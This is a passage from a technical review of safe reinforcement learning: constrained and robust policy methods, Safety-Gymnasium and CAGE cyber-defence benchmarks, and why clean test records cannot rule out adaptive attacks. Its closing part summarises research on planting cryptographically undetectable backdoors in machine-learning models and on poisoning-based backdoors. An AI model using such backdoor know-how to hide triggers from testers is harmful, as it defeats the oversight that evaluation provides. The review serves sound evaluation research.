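Delays in real training make the swings larger. The multiplier λ adds up the amounts by which the cost has exceeded the budget. If the cost stays at 40 for a hundred updates in the earlier example, λ climbs to 15. When the cost finally drops to the budget of 25, λ is still at its peak, so the policy keeps moving towards lower cost. λ begins to fall only when the cost is below 25, and then the same thing happens in reverse.

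The policy also takes time to respond. In the three-room problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary primal-dual method for 400,000 short episodes. One multiplier passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, and λ kept growing in between.

Errors in measuring cost add to this. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, blame much of the instability on poor cost estimates early in training. A wrong estimate moves λ in the wrong direction, which changes the policy and makes the old estimates even less accurate. They also add a squared term, in their case to train a diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They prove that this term does not change the best policy when the multiplier is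 optimal.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. Their multiplier depends on the present overspending and on how fast the cost is rising, as well as on the accumulated total:

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past e) + K_D·(recent rise in cost)), with e = J_c − d

The three constants set the weight of each part, and the ordinary update corresponds roughly to using K_I alone. With K_P = 0.05, a drop in cost from 40 to 20 immediately takes the K_P part from 0.75 to −0.25, while the accumulated total barely changes. This faster response damps the swings considerably. The method is better at meeting the budget, but the budget still applies to an average.

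### Small steps under a limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) is designed to keep the policy's cost near the budget throughout training. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) classifies it as a trust-region method, meaning that it limits how far the policy may move in each update. CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the return and cost of nearby policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the budget and whose average distance from the current policy is at most δ.

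The prediction gets worse as the policy moves, and the theorem bounds the damage. If each update solves its small problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ)²

ε_c is the largest average increase in long-run cost, across all states, from taking the new policy's next action instead of the old policy's. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε_c is about 1,400, so an ε_c of 0.1 allows an overrun of 140 on a budget of 25. This is a worst case and real overruns are usually far smaller, but the bound alone gives little reassurance. The practical algorithm also approximates each small problem from samples, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

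### What an average permits

A limit on average cost doesn't restrict how harm is spread across episodes. If 95% of episodes have a cost of 0 and 5% have a cost of 500, the average is 25, and the multiplier is updated just as it would be if every episode had a cost of 25.

Rare disasters are also hard to measure. If the training program runs 20 episodes per update, about 36% of batches contain no disaster. The measured cost is then 0, and with η = 0.01 the multiplier falls by 0.25, which makes the risky behaviour more attractive.

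One stricter limit that researchers have proposed is a cap on the average cost over the worst part of the distribution, called the conditional value at risk. In the example, the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 250, so a cap of 25 on that average rules the policy out. Another is a cap on the cost of every episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) does this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget shrinks as costs occur, and once it is gone the agent receives a large penalty instead of its usual reward. Since the agent can see how much is left, it can learn to be careful when little remains. The ideal version of this method keeps the cost within the budget almost surely (with probability one). In practice the penalty is finite, so the limits of penalties described in the previous section still apply.

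| A limit of 25 on | Share of episodes that may cost 500 |
|---|---|
| the average cost | 5% |
| the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 0.5% |
| the cost of every episode, almost surely | 0% |

*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) constrains more of the distribution by limiting the average shortfall below every level in a range. A policy with a good average can therefore still violate the constraint if its worst outcomes are too bad. Each level has its own multiplier, instead of one multiplier for the whole problem. Strong duality (a zero gap) still holds if the approximate solutions of the dual problem stay bounded.

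Lin and colleagues drop the budget and instead maximise a survival rate, which measures how slowly the probability of having stayed in safe states for n steps shrinks as n grows. An "emergency" controller tries to make this probability shrink as slowly as possible, even if the ordinary controller picks the worst possible actions. A survival rate is closer to the everyday meaning of safety than an average cost. But a system that leaves its safe states with probability 0.001 at each step has a steady survival rate and will still almost certainly fail in the long run.

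All these limits are defined by the probabilities in one environment. Even the almost-sure limit covers only events that have some chance of happening there.

### When the environment can change

Some methods don't require the designer to know the environment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples many possible models of a system's dynamics and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in each. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the real system, so the policy also meets the limit there with high probability, from the first episode on. The guarantee requires a starting policy that is safe for every model the designer considers possible.

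The number of samples required can be enormous, because the exponent in Vignola and colleagues' formula grows with the number of state variables. If each variable adds 5 to the exponent, 95% confidence takes about 440 samples for one variable and about 1.5 billion for four. The researchers find that far fewer work in practice. The method guarantees a limit on expected cost under the true dynamics, which are unknown but fixed in this setting.

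As the first section noted, each attacker strategy σ produces its own transition probabilities, P_σ. The duality theorem, the CPO bound and the last-iterate result all assume a single fixed P. They can show that a policy's expected cost is within the budget against one σ, but they don't bound its cost against any other. If the attacker adapts while the defender is still learning, P changes between updates and the convergence proofs no longer apply.

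The toy game from the first section shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the defender earns a point whenever it moves from d1 to a2, and reaching U has a cost of 1. In training, the attacker always moves from a1 to d1 and from a2 to d2, so play never reaches U. The measured cost is always zero, λ never rises above zero, and the best policy always chooses a2. This policy satisfies every limit in the table above for any budget, including zero. But an attacker that moves from a2 to U wins on its second move.

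The natural fix is to use a robust Markov decision process, in which the designer specifies an uncertainty set of transition probabilities and the agent maximises its return in the worst environment in the set. If the set contains P_σ for every σ in the threat model, the agent is optimising against the worst attacker in that model.

One can look for the policy that does best in its worst environment, or for the environment in which the best policy does worst. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives two proofs that, without a cost limit, these two problems have the same optimal value, a result called strong duality. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes the optimal policy and the worst environment as an equilibrium in a game between a decision-maker and an adversary.

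This requires an uncertainty set in which the environment's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which this condition fails and the two answers can differ. An intruder limited to two destructive actions in total, as in the threat model of Hsain and Almuhammadi, would break the condition, because attacking one host leaves fewer attacks for the others. Including the number of remaining attacks in the state restores the condition.

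Strong duality can fail when a cost limit is added, even for well-behaved sets. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this with a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The example can be pictured as a machine that is either running or in maintenance. The machine earns 1 for each step it runs and must also collect a minimum amount of maintenance, with γ = 0.5. While it runs, the agent can request maintenance, and the request fails with some probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of maintenance, the machine runs again.

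Earnings are lowest at a failure rate of 0.25, because the machine then spends more time in maintenance, while the maintenance requirement is hardest to meet at a failure rate of 0.75. A robust policy has to be judged by both worst cases, although no single environment has both failure rates. Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a requirement of 1, which no policy in the example can meet, since the most any policy can guarantee is about 0.22. But their formulas also give a gap for a feasible requirement of 0.1. The best policy then requests maintenance about 42% of the time and earns 1.727 in the worst case, while the dual problem gives 1.755.

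Even this small gap means that no multiplier gives the right policy the highest score. At the best multiplier, about 2.45, the right policy scores 1.727, while never requesting maintenance and always requesting it both score 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, the right policy would at least tie for the highest score at the best multiplier.

The ordinary proof fails because it relies on mixing policies. In a single environment, a memoryless policy can reproduce the frequencies of any mixture, but with several environments, a policy that reproduces them in one will generally miss them in another. Ma and colleagues mention work that recovers strong duality by considering a different set of policies. In this example, the agent only needs to toss a weighted coin at the start of each run and remember the result. If it always requests maintenance in 45% of runs, it meets the requirement on average and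 earns the full 1.755, but the other 55% of runs have no maintenance at all.

A duality gap doesn't prove that primal-dual training will fail, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but it removes the usual reason to expect success. Their algorithm, RRPO, doesn't use a multiplier. If the policy violates a limit in the worst case by more than a set tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it updates the policy to increase the return. In an experiment on a small grid, the agent never slipped during training but could slip during testing. RRPO learned a longer, safe path, while its non-robust version took the shortest one.

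A robust limit with a budget of zero over the whole threat model would be almost the same as the policy claim from the first section, because if even the worst attacker causes an expected cost of zero, no attacker in the set has any chance of reaching an unsafe state. RRPO's guarantee is weaker. More training reduces its error only down to a level proportional to c, the largest difference between two environments in the set. Ma and colleagues left this term out of an earlier version and added it after a discussion during peer review. In the toy game, one attacker moves from a2 to d2 and another moves to U, so c has its maximum value of 1.

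The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability, even in its worst environment. Ma and colleagues suggest starting episodes in random states to achieve this. If episodes can start in unsafe states, every policy has a positive cost, so none can meet a budget of zero.

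## How safe do such agents look in standard tests?

Most of the theorems about penalties and budgets assume that training finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee this. Researchers therefore compare trained agents on shared test environments to see how safe they are in practice. The best-known tests for constrained methods put a simulated robot among hazards, with no attacker. Tests of agents that defend computer networks include an attacker, but it follows a script.

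### Robots among hazards

Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released the Safety Gym test suite in 2019 and found that simple Lagrangian methods did well on it compared with other safe learning algorithms. In 2023, Ji and colleagues extended it into Safety-Gymnasium, now one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field.

In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in circles without touching certain areas and objects. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat surface and can only turn and drive forwards or backwards. In the velocity tasks, a walking or hopping robot must move forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. The simulator reports reward and cost separately, so each task is a CMDP.

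Researchers usually allow an average cost of 25 per episode. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents keep to such limits and how much this depends on the multiplier λ. They trained 2,480 agents on eight tasks, for 35 million steps each. They kept λ fixed in most runs, at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. A seed determines the random numbers in a training run, so comparing seeds shows how much of a result is luck.

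The λ that produced a given cost differed considerably between tasks, and results for the same λ varied widely between seeds. The same limit can also be strict in one task and loose in another. When Point drives in circles, lowering the limit below about 20 reduces return a lot, while raising it above 20 increases return very little.

Spoor and colleagues then adjusted λ automatically, using either the ordinary update or Stooke and colleagues' PID rule without its term for rising cost. They tested two limits per task and measured the average cost over the last 5% of training. The cost exceeded the limit in 11 of the 32 results, each averaged over ten seeds. With the ordinary update, this happened in 4 of 16 results, by 11% at most. With the PID rule, it happened in 7 of 16, and on one navigation task with a limit of 10, the average cost was 27.5. They tried only one setting of the PID rule,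 so better tuning might have helped.

Some runs can also go far over the limit even when the average is below it. With the PID rule and a limit of 25, the running robot HalfCheetah had an average cost of 16.8 across ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 28.3. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that large means at least one of the ten agents had a cost of about 60 or more. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. That seems sensible, although it would only make violations less likely.

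Setting the limit too high can also allow more unsafe behavior without improving the return. With the ordinary update, a one-legged hopping robot earned a return of 1,683 under limits of both 25 and 400, but its average cost was more than fourteen times as high under the looser limit, rising from 25 to 358.

### What happens in a single episode

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report both the average cost and the share of episodes without any violation. They compared eleven methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per method and 20 million training steps per run. They set the cost limit to zero, arguing that no positive number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They averaged the results over the last 50 episodes of training.

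The table shows four of the methods on the most hazardous level of a task in which Point has to reach a goal. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that keep each policy update small, and here they are combined with a Lagrange multiplier. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation | Average cost of the other episodes |
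|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | about 79 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | about 56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | about 81 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | about 66 |

Three of these methods have an average cost below 25, so they would pass the usual test. Yet their agents violate the safety requirement in 14% to 32% of episodes, and the cost in those episodes averages two to three times the limit. The averages are also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 18 for PPO-Lagrangian's cost and 8 for CPO's.

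CPO has the lowest cost in the table, but its reward is negative, so its agents are safer mainly because they don't do the task. Wagner and colleagues explain how this can happen with a small example. In the start state, one action leads to a second state, where the agent can choose between a harmless action and a risky one. The best policy goes to the second state and picks the harmless action. But early in training the agent still sometimes picks the risky one, so going to the second state adds to the expected cost. When CPO is over its limit, its updates only reduce cost as much as possible, so they never raise the probability of going to the second state.

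SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' method, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. They set this fraction to 75%, which leaves some room to improve the reward. They prove that in finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version converges to zero cost and to the best reward among zero-cost policies. In the tests, at least 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations on three of the easier tasks, compared with 66% to 79% on the four harder ones, which involve pushing objects or reaching goals.

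No method came close to perfect safety on those four tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect this is because cost signals are too rare and estimates from limited samples are too noisy, and they recommend extra safeguards when such agents are in use. They also reran the ten rival methods with a cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, those agents became less safe in line with the new limit but earned little extra reward, much like the hopping robot of Spoor and colleagues.

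All these figures come from the end of training. Wagner and colleagues don't consider safety during training because they assume that agents train in a simulator, where accidents do no damage. Those accidents matter for a robot that learns in the real world. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute frequent violations, including those under the PID rule, to oscillating multipliers. Their own update rule reduces violations by up to 74%, which still leaves about a quarter of them in the best case.

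Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, report no violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium. But they use a filter that overrides unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, so their method isn't soft.

Every cost reported in these tests is an estimated average over the random events of one simulator. The hazards can be hard to avoid, but their behavior isn't chosen to cause as much harm as possible.

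### Defending a network against a script

The CAGE challenges add an attacker. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership between governments, released the first challenge in August 2021 and two more in 2022, according to its *CAGE Challenge 4*. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organisers write the attackers specifically for each scenario.

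The second challenge, CAGE 2, is still popular because it is small. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes its network as 13 hosts in three parts separated by firewalls. The intruder starts among the user machines and must get through the enterprise machines to reach an operational target. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows part of the network in advance and takes the shortest path. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes the standard evaluation, in which a defender plays 1,000 episodes against B-line and another script, Meander.

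*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, in which a team of agents defends a larger enterprise network. Rice and colleagues explain that the team loses points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the intruder completes an action that disrupts operations. The organisers rank entries by their average score per episode.

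A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. KEEP scored −193.68 on the official leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert has a self-reported score of −129.53. The two defenders therefore avoid about 97% and 98% of the loss from doing nothing.

Both defenders learned with versions of PPO. Rice and colleagues mention no separate cost budget or Lagrange multiplier for either, so any safety they have comes from penalties in the reward. The CAGE results are therefore evidence about penalties, and the Safety-Gymnasium results mostly about constrained optimisation. Neither shows how well a constrained agent resists an intruder.

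### How much a CAGE 4 score depends on chance

When Rice and colleagues reran KEEP, it scored −191.34 on average, with a 95% interval from −203 to −180, which supports the published score. But scores vary widely between episodes, and about 89% of that variation comes from the defender's random choice of actions. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The leaderboard's first and second entries are 4.65 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

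Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues fixed some defects in KEEP's training program and used it to train three defenders from scratch. Their average scores ranged from −317 to −190, so the published score, which comes from one trained network, is weaker evidence of what the method usually produces.

KEEP did much worse without randomness. When it always took its most probable action, its score on the same scenarios fell from −187 to −552. A developer therefore can't assume that Massiani and colleagues' safety guarantee for an optimal policy run this way also holds for a trained network.

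The one-point penalty for each restore order also makes the two defenders harder to compare. On the same scenarios, KEEP scores 51 points worse than H-MARL Expert, but 40 of those points arise because KEEP gives about 77 restore orders per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37. Without the restore penalty, KEEP loses about 110 points and H-MARL Expert about 99, so they protect the network about equally well.

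A quirk of the simulator can distort scores even more. Restoring a machine takes five steps, and if an agent receives another order in the meantime, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts a point if it was a restore. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points, although the agents carried out the same actions as before.

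### A new script

As the first section noted, KEEP and H-MARL Expert lost about six times as many points against the hand-written Wrecker script as against the standard attacker. The totals understate the change because points lost to restore orders make up a large part of the loss against the standard attacker. Excluding those points, KEEP's loss rises more than ninefold, from about 110 to 1,042 points, and H-MARL Expert's rises from about 99 to 802. Yet KEEP restored machines slightly less often against Wrecker, about 74 times per episode instead of 77.

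Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against intermediate attackers to measure the separate effects of Wrecker's action probabilities and its preference for hosts it already controls.

| How the attacker chooses its actions | Weight on hosts it fully controls when choosing the next host | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No preference | −187 |
| As Wrecker | No preference | −317 |
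| As Wrecker | 4% | −325 |
| As Wrecker | 16% | −539 |
| As Wrecker | 32% | −773 |
| As Wrecker | 48% | −928 |
| Wrecker itself | 64% | −1,116 |

The new action probabilities alone add about 130 points to the loss, and most of the remaining increase comes from the preference for hosts the attacker already controls. Each row is a reasonable estimate of KEEP's expected score against one script, but the first row would have predicted the others poorly.

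A defender with full information can do much better against Wrecker than KEEP does. Rice and colleagues tested a hand-written defender that can see which hosts the intruder controls, and their figures imply that it scores about −275 against Wrecker, so Wrecker doesn't cause heavy losses to every defender. KEEP sees only alarms and other partial observations, so this comparison doesn't show how much better it could have done with the information it had.

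More training against Wrecker helped a little. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against it in three runs, which improved the average score by 26, 72 and 109 points. The best of these defenders still lost about 1,000 points per episode.

Wrecker is new to the defenders, but nobody optimised it to beat them. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) did train an attack planner against finished defenders and report that it worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average.

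## What does success against a set of test attackers prove?

Suppose a defender plays n test episodes and the intruder never wins. That record would be better than KEEP's or H-MARL Expert's. It would support a precise statistical claim about how often the tested attackers win, but the policy claim from the first section is about whether any attacker in the threat model can win.

### What a clean record shows

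If the attacker wins each episode with some unknown probability p, and the episodes are independent, then n episodes without a loss have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than 3/n, fewer than one tester in twenty would see a clean record, so statisticians call this value the upper 95% confidence limit. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in a procedure, but only for samples of more than 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false signals from 20 components, for which the exact formula gives a limit of 13.9% and 3/n gives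 15%.

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), the limit falls below 10% after 29 clean trials, below 1% after 299 and below 0.1% after 2,995.

A clean record can be strong evidence, but less so when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a system that fails in 1% of trials with one that fails in 0.5%. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the tested system is the safer one rise by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record raises those odds by a factor of only 1.3, and the less safe system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 trials.

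These calculations need independent trials, which are easy to miscount. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. Similarly, if a network defender survives 1,000 episodes against each of three attack scripts, its failure rate against that mix of scripts is probably below 0.1%. But an estimate of the share of all attackers that could beat it would have a sample size of three, even if the scripts were a random sample of attackers, and the upper limit would be 63%.

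As the section on constrained optimisation noted, a small batch of episodes can miss rare disasters. After fifty episodes without one, the confidence limit still allows 5.8% of episodes to cost 500, which would bring the average to 29, above the budget of 25. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves more generally that the true average may exceed the threshold even if every cost in the sample is identical, so a valid confidence bound needs a margin even when the sample shows no variation.

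### Twenty choices

All these limits apply to an average over the attackers in the test. The policy claim is about the worst attacker, and a low average doesn't put a useful limit on the maximum.

Consider an attack that consists of twenty choices between two actions, such as which of two hosts to probe next. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the defender stops all of them except one. A tester runs 10,000 episodes with an attacker that makes every choice by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one episode hits the winning sequence is

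1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^10,000 ≈ 0.95%

So about 99 testers in 100 would see no failures and correctly report that the attacker wins at most 0.03% of the time. The coin-tossing attacker wins about once in a million episodes, roughly 300 times less often than that limit, but an attacker who knows the sequence wins every time.

| Random trials | Upper limit after a clean record | Chance of missing the winning sequence | Success rate of an attacker who knows it |
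|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.998% | 100% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 99.95% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.05% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 38.5% | 100% |

More careful statistics would not help. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies systems that misbehave only in certain situations, which make up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of actual use. If L is the extra loss in those situations, then after m random tests, any estimate of the risk in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

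(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

With ε = 1/1,048,576, m = 10,000 and δ = L = 1, the bound is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies to every method of analysis, because a safe system and an unsafe one nearly always produce the same test results.

A tester could also use the results of earlier tests to choose each new one, but each failed test rules out only one sequence. Srivastava shows that if the dangerous situations are placed at random, m such tests still find one with probability at most mε, which is again about 0.95% here.

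The example depends on this lack of feedback. If the defender reacts visibly at the first wrong choice, each failed attempt reveals one correct choice, and the attacker needs at most 20 failures to work out the whole sequence. A tester who used the same feedback would find the sequence just as quickly. Real systems fall between these two cases, which is one reason a skilled tester can be far more useful than many random trials.

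### When the attackers change

There is a standard way to carry a test result over to different attackers. Let P be the distribution of attacks in the tests and Q the distribution in actual use. If no set of attacks is more than w times as likely under Q as under P, then

failure rate under Q ≤ w × failure rate under P

*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes such a bounded ratio as a common assumption for estimating risk in a new population. If 10,000 trials without a failure give a limit of 0.03% and w is 10, the failure rate in use is at most 0.3%.

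The attacker who knows the winning sequence always plays it, while the coin-tossing attacker plays it once in 1,048,576 episodes, so w is 1,048,576. The bound is then 1,048,576 × 0.0003, or about 315, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, the tester would need about 315 million clean random trials, about 300 times as many as it takes to try every sequence once.

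If the tests never include some attack, no finite w exists. Kaur notes that a clean result under one distribution then places no limit on harm under another without an added assumption that links the two. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) gives an exact threshold for the related problem of certifying a system for new conditions. If the system must act in every case, certification becomes impossible once the share of new cases outside the tested range exceeds the tolerated failure rate. With a tolerance of 1%, for example, certification is impossible if 2% of new cases are outside that range, however many tests cover the other 98%.

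### A position the agent never visited

In the toy game from the first section, training itself can leave such a gap. If the attacker always moves from a1 to d2 in training, play alternates between these two positions and the agent never sees d1.

Nothing in training rewards or punishes the agent for what it would do at d1. If it is a neural network, its choice there depends on its random starting weights and on what it learned elsewhere. One training run might produce an agent that would choose a1, and another might produce one that would choose a2. Both have a true failure rate of zero against the training attacker, so both have perfect records against it after any number of episodes. But the agent that would choose a2 loses to an attacker that moves to d1, waits for the defender to step to a2, and then moves to U.

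Something similar seems to happen in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker against a strong Go program that had learned by playing itself. The attacker won by reaching positions that the program misjudged, probably because the program had seen similar positions only early in its training.

A tester can look for these gaps by starting episodes in unusual states. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) tests teams of agents that share a reward and so should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. Its method starts episodes in states where the agents' expectations differ widely. In most of the experiments, this exposed more failures than choosing starting states at random or with a genetic algorithm. The number of failures found therefore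 depends on how the tester picks the tests, as well as on the agents. In the toy game, a single episode that starts at d1 shows which way the agent goes. A real network has far too many states to try them all, so the tester has to guess where the gaps are.

### The strongest mix of attackers

A tester might hope to avoid the problem by using the best possible mix of attackers. Game theory defines such a mix. Write v(π, σ) for the defender's expected result when it plays policy π against attacker σ. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides may randomise,

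max_π min_σ v(π, σ) = min_σ max_π v(π, σ) = v*

The value of the game is v*. No defender can do better than v* against an equilibrium attacker σ*. A perfect defender gets exactly v* against it, so v* looks like a natural pass mark.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this isn't enough. The equilibrium attacker plays each move a third of the time, and v* is 0. Against this attacker, a defender that always plays rock wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third, so its average is also 0. A perfect defender, which chooses at random, has the same record. But an attacker that always plays paper beats the rock-only defender in every round and only breaks even against the perfect one.

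The equilibrium mix limits how well the best defender can do, but other attacks can do more damage to a bad defender. Timbers and colleagues measured the difference in Leduc poker, a tiny form of poker used in research. A policy very close to equilibrium beat an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm, but it won only about 30% of what a best response to that agent would have won.

### What a trained attacker can show

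The measure that fits the policy claim is exploitability. For a defender's policy π, it is

v* − min_σ v(π, σ)

The attacker that achieves this minimum is the best response to π. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, and playing at random has an exploitability of 0.

Once the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem, so a tester can train an attacker by reinforcement learning. This is a much better test than a fixed script, because the attacker can adapt to the particular defender. But training may not find the best response. Any attacker σ that it does find satisfies

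v* − v(π, σ) ≤ exploitability of π

A learned attacker therefore gives a lower bound on how exploitable a defender is, but it can't rule out a worse attack.

Timbers and colleagues checked how close such bounds come to the true value by attacking simple policies in a reduced version of two-player Texas hold'em, where they could calculate that value exactly. They compared their learned attacker with local best response, an older method that looks a few moves ahead and uses a hand-written rule to judge positions. The table gives the amounts in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, summed over both seats.

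| Policy under attack | Learned attacker | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each method falls about a third short on one of the policies. The hand-written rule assumes an opponent that always calls, which is why it works so well on that policy. A tester with only one of these methods and no exact answer would not know whether the method had fallen short.

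In their chess experiment, the attacker learned to beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of data, but it found no way to beat the same agent after 100,000 batches or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a first game by chance. The agent was not especially strong. Its neural network alone couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at the lowest level, and with search added it couldn't beat any level above 5. So better opponents probably existed, even though the attacker's training didn't find one.

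Network defence has the same difficulty. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) builds a list of strategies for the attacker and another for the defender. In every round, each side adds a best response to the other's current mix of strategies. With exact best responses, this process reaches an equilibrium of the full game. But computing exact best responses is infeasible in a large simulated network, so the method trains approximate ones. If a round produces no better attack, either none exists or the training missed it.

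If training fails to find a safe defence, that doesn't prove there isn't one either, as the first section noted. If a network survives only when the defender makes one particular sequence of twenty choices, a learner that tries 10,000 random sequences has a 99% chance of missing it, even though a perfectly safe defence exists. Learners can also fail on less contrived problems. The constrained agent in the previous section, for example, avoided the state where a harmless, high-reward policy began. Hsain and Almuhammadi point out that in a finite safety game, exactly one side has a winning strategy from any position. If training finds a winning strategy for neither side, we don't know which side has one.

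### Attacks that no feasible test can find

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a clever tester with enough computing power would eventually find every attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. A dishonest company can add a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

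Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can easily check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks whether parts of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no feasible way to find even one input where the two classifiers' answers differ. Seeing some working attacks doesn't help the tester make a new one.

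For two simple types of model, the company can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and even someone who inspects all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell the result from an honest model. Such backdoors also affect attempts to certify that a classifier is robust, which means that small changes to an input never change its answer. If an honest training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a backdoored copy would look the same to any efficient test, yet every input would have a nearby one that fools it.

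The theorem assumes that the trainer is dishonest, that testers have limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It covers classifiers, not agents that act over many steps. A policy that chooses between two actions has the same form as a classifier, so the signature construction probably carries over, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't treat that case. They suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as checking the training process, including the source of its random numbers.

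Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only choose the labels of training examples can't create a backdoor this hard to recover. If the training procedure can learn the secret trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. But this requires examples that set off the backdoor, which a tester may not have.

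An organisation that trains its own network defender has little reason to think the defender contains a hidden signature scheme. The theorem still matters because it rules out a general guarantee that efficient testing will find every winning attack.

### When tests do prove safety

In some cases, however, tests can establish the policy claim, most simply when the tester can try every attack. In the twenty-choice example, a fast simulator can easily run the 1,048,576 episodes needed to cover every sequence. This is a proof only if the defender and the network behave the same way each time. If either involves chance, a sequence that fails once may succeed the next time. Exhaustive testing also quickly becomes impractical as attacks get longer. If an attacker had two options at each of the 500 steps of a CAGE 4 episode, the number of sequences would have 151 digits.

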